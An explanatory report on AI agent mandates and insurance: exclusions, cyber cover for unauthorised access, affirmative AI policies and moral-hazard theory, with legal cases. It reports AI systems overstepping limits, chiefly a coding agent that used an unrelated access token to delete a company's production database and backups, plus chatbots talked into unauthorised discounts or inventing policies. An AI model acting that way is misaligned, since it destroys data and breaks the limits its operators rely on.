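# Whether insurance exclusions push operators to declare broader or vaguer mandates for AI agents

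## What is an agent mandate, and how can insurance depend on it?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by acting on other systems, for example by sending messages, moving money, editing records or running code. A business that deploys an agent (the operator) normally writes down what the agent may do, which tools and data it may use, and what limits apply. This written statement, the agent mandate, might be a governance document, a schedule to a contract or a few lines in the agent's own instructions. Engineers and auditors read mandates, and insurers have begun to ask for them too, because an insurer that agrees to pay for an agent's mistakes wants some idea of what those mistakes could be.

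An insurer can also make payment depend on whether the operator had authorized the act that caused the loss. Any policy term with that effect is a scope-based rule. Under such a rule, the operator both writes the mandate and collects the insurance money, so it may gain from a mandate that authorizes more than it needs, or from one worded so loosely that almost any act could pass as authorized.

Suppose a retailer's customer-service agent has a mandate to issue refunds of up to $200, but its credentials let it issue refunds of any size and change customers' accounts. Such access is not unusual. *Agentic AI* (2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, describes support agents that check a customer's account, reset the password and send the follow-up message automatically.

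### Mandate, permissions and conduct

The retailer's written mandate differs from the agent's permissions, and the agent's conduct may differ from both. Permissions are what the agent's credentials and tools technically let it do, regardless of the mandate. Conduct is what the agent actually does. On most days nobody notices the difference, because requests such as a $60 refund for a broken lamp fall within both the mandate and the permissions. A $900 refund breaks the mandate, but the permissions still allow it.

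An agent can also exceed its permissions by making a promise, which requires no credentials. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts a 2026 social media post about a small British business whose chatbot had no authority to grant discounts. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading it to offer 80 percent off, received a coupon code, and placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The ordering system rejected the code, but the customer paid a deposit anyway and typed the code into the comments box. The owner then had to cancel the order and return the money.

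An unauthorized act isn't necessarily harmful. In March 2026 a customer got the restaurant chain Chipotle's service agent to answer coding questions, which was well outside its job. According to CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026), this caused the company a little embarrassment at most. Authorized acts can still be expensive. The actuary James Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, imagines an agent with authority to write on behalf of a claims adjuster. The agent misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant. A scope-based rule would decide coverage by authority alone, so the insurer might well pay for the misdirected offer and refuse a more innocent-looking loss.

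All three differed from one another in a real case in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes a coding agent doing a routine task in a test environment. When the agent ran into a credential problem, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the company's cloud host. That volume held the live customer database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and the outage lasted 30 hours according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that its permissions also allowed deleting production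 data. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) treats instructions and access as separate layers of authority, and observes that access usually determines how much damage is possible.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted a rule that began with "NEVER" in capitals and prohibited destructive or irreversible *git* commands. Git is the tool that programmers use to track versions of their code, and deleting a storage volume through a cloud host's interface is not a git command. Crane treats the deletion as a plain breach of the rules, and most engineers would probably agree. The rule's scope is still open to argument, though, and this matters more for insurance than for engineering. A lawyer seeking cover could argue that this rule, at least, did not apply to the deletion, and the insurer's lawyer would reply that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

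### Broad mandates and vague mandates

The retailer's current mandate is narrow and clear: "The agent may issue refunds of up to $200 per order." The retailer could loosen it in two quite different ways.

- **Broad:** "The agent may issue refunds of any amount and may change any detail of a customer's account."
- **Vague:** "The agent may take reasonable steps to resolve customer complaints."

If the agent refunds $900 to an angry customer on a $120 order, the text of the broad mandate clearly authorizes it. Under the vague mandate, the retailer will argue that a generous refund is a reasonable way to end a complaint, the insurer will question whether $900 was reasonable, and a third party will have to settle the dispute. Breadth is how many acts a mandate clearly authorizes, while vagueness is how many acts it neither clearly authorizes nor clearly excludes. A mandate can therefore be both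 narrow and vague, as in "may issue small refunds where appropriate."

Broad and vague mandates both improve the operator's chance of arguing that a given act was authorized, but with a broad mandate the operator is at least open about what the agent may do. An underwriter, the person at the insurer who decides whether to accept a risk and at what price, can read that the agent may refund any amount and charge accordingly. A mandate to take "reasonable steps" gives the underwriter very little information for judging the risk.

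Evidence of an agent's authority can also come from outside the written mandate. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's guide, applies the American law of agency, which governs when one party's acts count as another's. Under that law, a principal can confer actual authority through explicit instructions, through settings and permission toggles, or by repeatedly letting the agent do something without stepping in. A principal who knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorized act may thereby ratify it. A retailer that has watched its agent issue $300 refunds for six months without objecting may have authorized them, even if the mandate doesn't allow them. So unless the insurance policy ties "authorized" to a named document, an operator might widen the agent's authority without changing the mandate, by giving the agent broad credentials and routinely tolerating what it does with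 them. Courts developed these doctrines for human agents, and how far they will apply them to software is an open question.

### The parts of an insurance policy

A policy opens with declarations, a page naming the policyholder, the period, the limits and the premium. The coverage grant, which insurers usually call the insuring agreement, comes next. Physicians Insurance's *Understanding Your Policy* describes it as generally broad, then narrowed by the exclusions, definitions, conditions and endorsements. For example, the Missouri Department of Insurance's *Understanding Your Automobile Insurance Policy* lists, among typical exclusions, damage that occurs while the owner uses the car for deliveries.

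The retailer's $200 limit could appear in almost any part of the contract. The entries in the right-hand column are made-up examples for the refund agent, not terms that any insurer offers.

| Part | What it does | How the $200 limit could enter it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage grant | States which losses the insurer will pay | The insurer pays only for losses from listed functions, and the list reads "refunds up to $200" |
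| Exclusion | Removes certain losses from the coverage grant | The insurer does not pay for acts outside the mandate |
| Condition | Sets a duty that the policyholder must perform to keep the cover | A person must approve every refund above $200 |
| Endorsement | Changes the terms of an existing policy | A two-page attachment adds the exclusion at renewal |
| Sublimit | Caps payment for one kind of loss below the policy's overall limit | The insurer pays at most $50,000 a year for unauthorized refunds on a $5 million policy |
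| Application | Records what the buyer told the insurer before the policy began | The retailer writes that the agent "cannot" refund more than $200 |

In the last row, the mandate forbids the agent to refund more than $200, but its credentials allow it to. An operator that copies the mandate into its insurance application as a description of the agent's permissions has given the insurer false information. If the misstatement is material, meaning that it would have affected the insurer's decision or price, the insurer may be able to rescind the policy, which cancels it from its start. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that some insurers now use endorsements that require policyholders to disclose their AI use and how they govern it as a condition of cover. Poor governance can then lead to a loss of cover as well as a higher premium.

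Quanyan Zhu's *Insurance of Agentic AI* (2026) includes specimen policy clauses. One begins, "Coverage applies only to Scheduled AI Systems and Scheduled Agentic Functions". The schedule would list the tools, connections and permissions that the insurer has approved. Zhu intends the clause to prevent a low-risk assistant from gradually becoming a high-risk agent without the insurer's knowledge, but warns against drafting it so narrowly that an ordinary model update voids the cover. Another clause requires documented human confirmation, or an equivalent control, for material transactions. A third requires the insured to preserve logs and approval records as a condition of payment.

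Many policies contain no such terms because they never mention AI. Insurers call any cover for AI losses under these policies silent coverage, and cover that expressly names AI losses affirmative coverage. Leaving AI unmentioned can hurt either the insurer or the policyholder. Ropes & Gray point out that a cyber policy usually covers security incidents and data breaches, and a chatbot inventing a fact is neither. A retailer can therefore lack cover for reasons unrelated to its agent's mandate.

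One reason an insurer would care about the scope of an agent's mandate is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care, or more risk, when someone else bears part of the loss. For example, a retailer fully insured against mistaken refunds has less reason to pay anyone to check them.

Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier buyers to seek cover priced for average ones. If an insurer cannot tell which retailers tightly restrict their agents' credentials, retailers with loose restrictions get a bargain, and the safer ones may decide not to buy cover.

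Zhu argues that the central underwriting question is what authority the business has delegated to the system, under what controls and approvals, and adds that businesses may change how they deploy and monitor agents once they have cover. A list of authorized functions seems a sensible way to address both issues, since the insurer prices the listed functions and declines to pay for the rest. This works well enough if the list is accurate, but the insurer depends on the policyholder to supply it.

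### Why the operator stays liable

This matters mainly because an operator can be liable for its agent's unauthorized acts. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a very small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the airline's site that stated the opposite. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused his request.

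Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

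One should be cautious about relying on this decision. The tribunal hears claims of up to C$5,000, according to Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, and Air Canada put up a thin defence: it relied on its tariff without filing the relevant part, and gave no information about how the chatbot worked. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had lost money by relying on it. Ropes & Gray summarize the outcome more loosely, as an order to honour the discount the chatbot had invented. The finding of negligence matters here because Rivers never asked what Air Canada had authorized the chatbot to say, and a perfectly drafted mandate would not obviously have helped. The award was small, but a chatbot can repeat the same wrong answer to everyone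 who asks, and ten thousand such awards would total about C$6.5 million.

Other legal rules have much the same effect. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a business is responsible for what it led customers reasonably to believe its agent was authorised to do, and customers do not see the mandate. Hinojosa argues that courts should apply this doctrine unchanged to customer-service chatbots. A contract with the software vendor may shift some of the cost, but as Frankfurt Kurnit note, it does not bind consumers or regulators. In California, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still raise other defences, including those about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

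UNCITRAL, the United Nations trade law commission, also has a template law for contracts, the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which binds nobody until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent this attribution.

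Operators are not always bound by what their agents do. The British shop owner cancelled the 80 percent order, and a customer who has spent an hour wearing down a chatbot would struggle to argue that they reasonably relied on it. UNCITRAL offers countries a similar rule in its optional article 8, under which the other party cannot rely on an action if the operator could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. American law is less settled. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) raises the case of a purchasing agent that oversteps by filling gaps in its instructions, and asks whether the resulting agreement binds the user. But the argument that an agent was not supposed to do something is weak against an ordinary customer who had no reason to suspect a problem.

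In the retailer example, an impostor persuades the agent to change the email address on a customer's account, then spends $3,000 of that customer's store credit. The customer wants the credit back, even though the agent had no authority to change accounts. If the retailer's policy covers this kind of loss, the insurer pays, less any deductible, unless a scope-based rule applies. Under such a rule, the agent's lack of authority defeats the claim, and the retailer bears the whole $3,000.

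If the mandate had included the words "and may change account details", the insurer would have paid, even though the agent would have been no safer and its credentials would have been the same. The insurer would also have had trouble independently checking the retailer's version of events. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) describes the same difficulty for banks, which may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. Li adds that the audit trail an agent leaves is often thin. The outcome of a claim may therefore depend largely on the operator's own document. In this example, five extra words in that document are worth $3,000 to the retailer, not counting any extra premium the insurer would have charged for them.

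## Do current policies make payment depend on what an agent was authorized to do?

The retailer's insurer in the $3,000 example, which refused to pay for unauthorized acts, was imaginary, and real insurers with the same clause are hard to find. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vast majority of AI agent risk falls under "silent coverage", in cyber, professional liability and general liability policies whose premiums were set without accounting for it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents and benefits if buyers distrust their old policies. But the law firm Fenwick, which sells no insurance, describes the same starting point in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* and adds that insurers are now narrowing each type of policy separately.

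Payment depends on the agent's authority under some policies but not others. Blanket AI exclusions remove coverage for a loss whether or not the agent had authority. Many cyber policies pay only if somebody got into a system without authorization, so a claim can fail because the agent had authority. The new policies that explicitly cover AI mostly pay when a system fails, and some may pay only for a system or use that the operator has described to the insurer.

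### Exclusions that ignore authority

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers base their policies on. A general liability policy pays when other people claim for bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel and invasion of privacy. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional endorsements that exclude generative AI from this cover. The widest, CG 40 47, excludes all three kinds of injury when they arise out of generative AI (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under a separate policy for products and completed work.

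The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 40 48, has a single operative sentence, which excludes coverage for personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative artificial intelligence. The rest of the one-page form defines that term as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses such as text, images, audio, video or code. CG 35 08, also an Insurance Services Office *Exclusion* (2025), has the same definition. Neither form mentions permission, instructions or purpose. If the retailer's agent libels a customer, the insurer can refuse to pay whether the agent was handling a refund or doing something unrelated.

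The retailer would therefore not recover any cover by rewriting its mandate. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) notes that courts read "arising out of" broadly and require only a causal connection, so even a claim with a tangential link to generative AI could fall within the exclusion. The retailer's best remaining argument would be that a person caused the injury and the agent was not involved. The exclusion might therefore encourage the retailer to keep poor logs, but it gives the retailer no reason to write a broad mandate.

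These endorsements also matter less in the refund agent's case than their publicity suggests. An over-generous refund involves no bodily injury, property damage or libel, so a general liability policy would not have covered it even without them.

The insurer W. R. Berkley goes considerably further, with an "absolute" AI exclusion for three other types of policy: directors' and officers' liability, which covers claims against a company's managers; errors and omissions, which covers claims over professional mistakes; and fiduciary liability, which covers claims against people who look after others' money. *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, a National Law Review article by lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth, reproduces the full text. The exclusion removes coverage for claims based upon, arising out of or attributable to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial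 Intelligence" by anyone.

Two of the examples listed in Berkley's exclusion bear directly on mandates. The first is promises or agreements that a chatbot or virtual customer service agent makes, or allegedly makes. The bereavement discount that Air Canada's chatbot offered Jake Moffatt would be an example, and the exclusion applies regardless of what the company had authorized. The second is the policyholder's own "inadequate or deficient policies, practices, procedures, or training relating to Artificial Intelligence". A mandate is such a policy or procedure, so if a client sues because the operator wrote a careless mandate, Berkley can refuse that claim too.

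Whether an AI exclusion applies still depends heavily on how the policy defines AI. Berkley's definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Hunton lawyers expect disputes because few of the people who sell, buy or judge insurance can explain how such a system works internally. Gale (2025), in *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions*, compared several insurers' filings and found no consistent approach. Berkley's wording might cover a plain statistical model. Frederick Mutual defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence". Philadelphia Insurance, in a filing it later withdrew, defined generative AI as the content and not the tool. ISO's narrower definition might leave out a biased scoring program that only ranks job applicants. An operator with one of these exclusions has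 more to gain from arguing that its software falls outside the definition than from arguing about what the software was authorized to do. However, an agent built on a language model will be hard to place outside any of these definitions, because it produces text and often code.

How many policies contain these exclusions is much less clear than their wording. In October 2025 Gale reported that insurers had put them into few policies, if any. Filings then rose quickly. Insuraviews, a firm that tracks insurers' regulatory filings, analysed more than 40,000 forms that American insurers filed between January 1 and April 21, 2026. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026), from a trade association of insurance agents, summarizes the results:

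- Exclusions of all kinds made up 38 percent of the filings, about twice the share of coverage extensions.
- About 40 percent of the generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a primary policy has run out.
- Seven insurers made over 60 percent of the generative AI filings. Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28 percent.
- Regulators had approved a little over 41 percent and rejected less than 1 percent.

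PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a much higher approval figure from the news site The Information, which reported that states granted more than 80 percent of requests to exclude AI from general liability policies, including those from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. The two figures probably differ because they cover different sets of filings. Many of the filings in the Insuraviews data must also have been awaiting a decision, since so few were rejected outright. When regulators did object, they cited overly broad language, missing definitions, terms removing the insurer's duty to defend, or conflicts with new state AI laws.

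Neither figure measures adoption. An insurer may file a form to have it available, then attach it only to accounts it considers risky. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of the AI insurer Testudo, predicted in Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* that 95 percent of insurers would use the ISO exclusions immediately, but his company sells the replacement cover. In August 2026 Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, still described the filings as a likely prelude to adoption, according to Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. In London, Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, showed a forum of the Lloyd's Market Association an absolute exclusion with almost exactly Berkley's wording. This suggests interest from Lloyd's insurers, but a presentation slide doesn't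 show that they have put the exclusion in their contracts.

### Cover that depends on unauthorized access

Many cyber and crime policies pay for losses from unauthorized access, so a claim can fail because someone had permission. Payment depends on the scope of authority, as in the retailer's example, but the effect is reversed: the operator usually has a stronger claim if the access was unauthorized.

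The New York Court of Appeals applied such a term in *Universal Am. Corp. v Nat'l Union Fire Ins. Co. of Pittsburgh, PA* (2015). Universal American sold government-regulated health plans as an alternative to Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people. Doctors and other providers submitted bills directly into its computer system, which, by Universal's account, approved and paid the great majority without human review. Universal lost more than $18 million to bills for treatment that nobody had received.

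Universal had bought cover for "computer systems fraud" a few months earlier, at a premium of $170,500 a year, with a limit of $10 million and a deductible of $250,000 for each loss. The policy covered losses resulting directly from a fraudulent "entry" of electronic data into Universal's system or "change" of data within it. National Union refused the claim.

Universal argued that a "fraudulent entry" meant a fraudulent input, which would include a bill for treatment that never took place. Judge Rivera, writing for the court, held that "fraudulent" described the act of entering the system, not the data entered. The policy therefore covered hacking, meaning deceitful access that violates the integrity of the computer system, but not false information entered by authorized users.

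The court found support for this reading elsewhere in the policy. The headings referred to computer systems. The policy also excluded losses from fraudulent paper documents used to prepare electronic data, an exclusion that would have made no sense if the policy had been meant to cover fraudulent content. The court thought the wording unambiguous, and Universal recovered nothing.

The parallel with an AI agent is fairly close. Universal's system received and paid claims, as it was designed to, and no one stole a password. Similarly, an agent that uses its own login to issue a thousand unjustified refunds hasn't broken into any system.

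Unlike AI agents, the authorized users in *Universal* were outside businesses run by people. The ruling also concerned one clause under New York law, and a different clause could produce a different result. The company Universal relied on a Connecticut case, *Owens, Schine & Nicola v. Travelers*, in which the policy covered the use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer of money. The trial court found that clause ambiguous about how much computer use it required, although the parties later agreed to have the decision vacated. Rivera distinguished *Owens* because its clause was far broader.

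*Universal* also leaves operators unsure which kind of authority counts. Presumably no one at Universal had authorized providers to submit false bills, but the providers were still authorized users because they had a right to use the system. If a court treated an agent the same way, the agent's credentials would matter more than its mandate. The retailer could point out that its mandate allowed only refunds of up to $200, and the insurer would reply that the retailer had given the agent a login that could change accounts.

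A narrow mandate may therefore help the retailer less than it hopes, while a broad one could seriously weaken its case. If the mandate let the agent change any account detail, the retailer would have little basis for arguing that a change was unauthorized. Restricting the agent's permissions would help the retailer's case more than narrowing the mandate's wording, because an agent without access to accounts would have to get that access from somewhere else, as the PocketOS agent did.

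The impostor in the retailer's example is a harder case. He had no right to the customer's account, so the retailer would call him an intruder. But he used a public chat window, and the agent made the change with its own valid login. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives almost this question as its example of a gray area: whether manipulating a deployed language model through its inputs counts as unauthorized access to a computer system. *Universal* points toward the insurer's answer but does not settle the question.

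Insurers have begun to discuss the problem openly. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters article from August, reports the views of eight executives and some analysts. In one example, a company lets an agent into its network to fix security vulnerabilities. The agent exploits a vulnerability on its own initiative, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. The company suffers a loss, but there is no conventional hacker and perhaps no unauthorized access at the start. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of the AI insurer Armilla, said that some agent losses would "absolutely" fall within cyber policies, and that the harder cases are those without an attacker or misused credentials. Some insurers may treat a costly decision by an agent "acting as designed" as a non-cyber event.

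Lawyers draw a similar line. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* suggests that cyber cover may still apply when an agent causes a conventional incident such as a data breach, while a poor decision within the agent's granted authority may look more like an operational or professional liability loss. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* takes the same view of an agent that deletes its owner's records with valid credentials, because there is no attacker and possibly nothing to trigger the policy.

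The Reuters article reports that cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI, not adding exclusions. Serene Davis, the head of cyber at the insurer QBE, said that losses remain covered when an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident. The exposed data in the network example might well qualify. Tom Hughes of the International Underwriting Association said in June 2026 that common clauses in cyber policies could cover AI risks unintentionally, according to Insurance Times (2026). Definitions vary a lot between policies, but where a policy pays simply because data leaked or a network went down, the agent's authority may hardly matter.

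Crime policies, which cover theft and fraud, can pose a similar problem. In a leaflet of questions for companies' risk managers, Chubb asks whether exclusions for an "authorised instruction" could invalidate claims over deepfakes. Chubb is presumably worried about cases where an employee with full authority to make payments sends money to a fraudster who has imitated the boss's voice. An insurer could try to apply the same exclusion when an agent with authority to pay invoices pays a forged one. If the operator had broadly authorized the agent to make payments, that would support the insurer's argument that the payment was authorized.

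### Policies that cover AI by name

Affirmative AI cover seems the most likely place to find a clause about an agent's mandate, because these insurers know they are insuring AI. But in the clearest public description of a payment trigger, exceeding the AI's limits leads to payment rather than ruling it out. Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's, offers a warranty for AI products. Michael Giuliano of the risk firm McGill and Partners told GARP (2025), an association of risk managers, that the warranty pays if a chatbot "operates outside its defined parameters and causes financial loss".

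Suppose the retailer's agent has a refund limit of $200 but refunds $900. The warranty would seem to pay, because the agent operated outside its parameters. If the mandate had authorized refunds of any amount, the insurer could argue that the agent had done what its owner wanted. A vague mandate would be little better, because the retailer would first have to show what the parameters were. This kind of cover therefore gives the operator a reason to declare a narrow, clear mandate, whereas a scope-based exclusion would encourage a broader or vaguer one.

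Giuliano's description leaves some doubt, because "parameters" could mean a promised error rate rather than a limit on authority. Armilla's liability policy, a separate product, raises the same doubt. According to Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers*, the policy covers other people's financial losses from "AI model underperformance", including errors, inaccurate outputs and hallucinations (confident statements the model has made up). The newsletter *Affirmative AI Liability Insurance* also lists failures to perform as intended. The mandate is an obvious place to look for what the operator intended, but an accuracy target in a sales contract would do equally well.

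Other insurers describe coverage that has little to do with what an agent was authorized to do. Testudo's policy covers financial loss to third parties from negligent acts, errors or misstatements in AI outputs, along with defamation, intellectual property infringement, injury, property damage and unintended disclosure of data. Atrium, one of its backers, says it is for third-party claims that a conventional general liability policy may not cover. Jones's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses* describes a smaller policy from HSB, a Munich Re company, for injury, damage and advertising claims arising from a business's use of AI. Munich Re's own aiSure product, which dates from 2018, instead backs a performance guarantee that the insured company gives its customers, according to Leung and colleagues, so payment depends on what the company promised.

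However, insurers that examine a system before covering it may want to cover only that system, or only the use they examined. Armilla tests models for vulnerabilities before agreeing to cover them, and avoids anything related to medical diagnostics or mental health, according to The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?*. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC combines its liability cover with a standard and an audit, and bases prices on how safe the system is. Testudo promised not to require invasive audits, but would not insure companies that customize foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build applications.

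Suppose Armilla has insured an agent that handles refunds for a chain of pharmacies, and the agent starts telling customers what their symptoms mean. Armilla would probably object to paying a claim that resulted from this advice. Whether it could refuse depends on how the contract describes the insured system, so an operator that foresaw the problem would want the broadest description the insurer would accept. Armilla markets its current policy, with limits of up to $25 million, as "all-risks", which suggests broad cover but doesn't show how the contract identifies the system.

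Leung and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to map this market. They listed 55 threats, from hallucination to rogue agents, and 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as affirmatively covered, silent, excluded, or without a public position, and settled disagreements by discussion. There was no public position for 969 combinations. Of the remaining 461, 52.7 percent were affirmative, 27.5 percent silent and 19.7 percent excluded. AIUC's product had the broadest claimed cover, at 44 of the 55 threats. Berkley's exclusion removed cover for 39 threats. The ISO endorsements were coded as removing cover for only three, because the coders counted only threats that the published wording captures directly. The real number could be much higher.

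The study codes insurers' public statements rather than their contracts, a limit it stresses. If a product page named hallucination, the coders marked hallucination as affirmatively covered, even though an actual claim would depend on the full policy. The study therefore treats its count of affirmative cover as an upper bound. None of its four codes records whether payment depends on the agent's authority. A policy advertised as covering rogue agents could therefore count as affirmative even if the contract excludes acts outside a documented mandate.

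Public material on the policies of Armilla, Testudo and HSB includes no executed or filed wording that excludes acts outside an agent's mandate. The public descriptions of AIUC's and Munich Re's products do not mention such an exclusion, although their contracts might. Claims that these exclusions are already standard come mainly from anonymous promotional websites. The closest actual wording is a specimen clause proposed by Zhu, an academic, that would limit cover to scheduled systems and functions. The premise that insurers currently refuse to pay for acts outside an agent's mandate is therefore unproven, and probably false for most operators today.

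Underwriters could still make the mandate matter by asking about it before they sell a policy. Hopkins's suggested questions for application forms cover who will check the AI's output, what training its users will receive, whether the system is open or ring-fenced, and how the company protects it from attack, but not what an agent may do. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters believed that their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one business in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Insurers that confident may see little need for a scope clause.

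That could change. The Insuraviews presenters expect AI exclusions to split into two types, blanket exclusions and those that restore cover for AI use that the policyholder has disclosed and an outsider can audit. Under the second type, cover would depend on a disclosure that the operator writes, and a broad or loosely worded disclosure would restore more cover. Trout and colleagues find that affirmative cover is at an early stage and inconsistent. They want industry bodies to publish model language for AI definitions, exclusions and triggers, which could help a standard scope clause spread quickly.

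### One mandate, two insurers

An operator that buys several policies may want a different mandate for each. Suppose the retailer's agent, while cleaning up duplicate records, merges the accounts of 2,000 customers, who can then see one another's addresses and orders. The customers claim $80,000 in total. The retailer has a cyber policy that pays for privacy claims after unauthorized access, and an AI liability policy that pays only for functions listed in its schedule, which is copied from the mandate.

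The retailer would want to tell the cyber insurer that the agent was not authorized to access those accounts, and the AI insurer that managing accounts was part of the agent's job. A mandate allowing the agent to "change any detail of a customer's account" supports the AI liability claim and undermines the cyber claim, while a mandate limited to refunds of up to $200 does the opposite. A vague mandate lets the retailer try both arguments, at least until the two insurers share information about the claims.

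Whether the retailer prefers a broad or a narrow mandate would probably depend on which policy would pay more. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a company with $5 million of cyber insurance whose policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim because of a sublimit. If the loss were large enough, that company would recover more for an intrusion than for an AI mistake, so it would want a mandate narrow enough to make its agent look like an intruder.

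| Kind of policy term | Pressure on the mandate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO endorsements and Berkley's absolute exclusion | None, because authority is irrelevant | Published text of the exclusions; no count of policies that contain them |
| Cyber or crime cover that requires unauthorized access | Narrower, though permissions may matter more | The Court of Appeals' ruling on human users, and insurers' comments on agents |
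| AI cover that pays when a system underperforms | Narrower and clearer | Descriptions by Armilla and in GARP, not contracts |
| AI cover limited to a described system or use | Broader | Inference from how insurers select risks, and Zhu's specimen clause |
| Exclusion for acts outside a documented mandate | Broader or vaguer | No executed or filed wording in public material from Armilla, Testudo or HSB |

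## When does it pay to declare a broader mandate?

Suppose the retailer did find an insurer that refused to pay for acts outside its agent's mandate. In the earlier example, the words "and may change account details" were worth $3,000 on a single claim. But the retailer must write the mandate before it knows which claims will arise, and the insurer may charge more for a broader one. Whether the broader mandate pays therefore depends on what the insurer can see and how it sets the premium. Economists worked out most of the relevant theory in the 1970s while studying carelessness.

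### What insurance does to care

*On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) analyzes moral hazard separately for insurers that can and cannot observe how careful a policyholder is. Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000) illustrates both cases with someone who faces a 10 percent chance of a $100,000 liability. A $1,000 precaution would reduce the chance to 7 percent. It is worth taking because it prevents $3,000 of expected loss.

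If the policy covers the full $100,000 and the insurer cannot observe care, the policyholder has no financial reason to spend the $1,000. The insurer expects this and charges $10,000. If the policy covers only $60,000, the policyholder pays the other $40,000 of any loss, so the precaution saves them $1,200 on average. They take it, and the insurer can charge 7 percent of $60,000, or $4,200. Including the precaution and an average uninsured loss of $2,800, partial cover costs the policyholder $8,000 a year, compared with $10,000 for full cover.

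If an insurer can observe care, it can offer full cover for $7,000 to anyone who takes the precaution. The total is again $8,000, but the policyholder no longer bears any risk.

Shavell adds that an insurer able to check care only after an accident can get the same result by refusing claims from policyholders who failed to take a stipulated level of care. An exclusion for acts outside an agent's mandate closely resembles this, but Shavell assumes that the policy sets the level of care. If the exclusion instead refers to the operator's own document, the operator can relax the standard by rewriting the document.

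Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that if an insurer cannot observe the policyholder's care, and care makes accidents less likely, the best policy includes a deductible, an amount that the policyholder pays on each claim. A deductible alone is best if care affects only the chance of an accident, not its size, and the insurer is risk-neutral, meaning that it is concerned only with average costs.

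The reasoning is that the policyholder's share of a loss should depend on how strongly the loss suggests carelessness. If care doesn't affect the size of a loss, a $900,000 accident is no stronger evidence of carelessness than a $9,000 one, so the policyholder should pay the same amount towards each. *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023) also describes the opposite case, where care affects only the size of a loss. The best policy then covers losses in full up to some amount and larger losses only in part. AI agents probably fall between the two cases, because a cap on refunds in the agent's credentials mainly limits the size of a loss, while better testing makes losses rarer.

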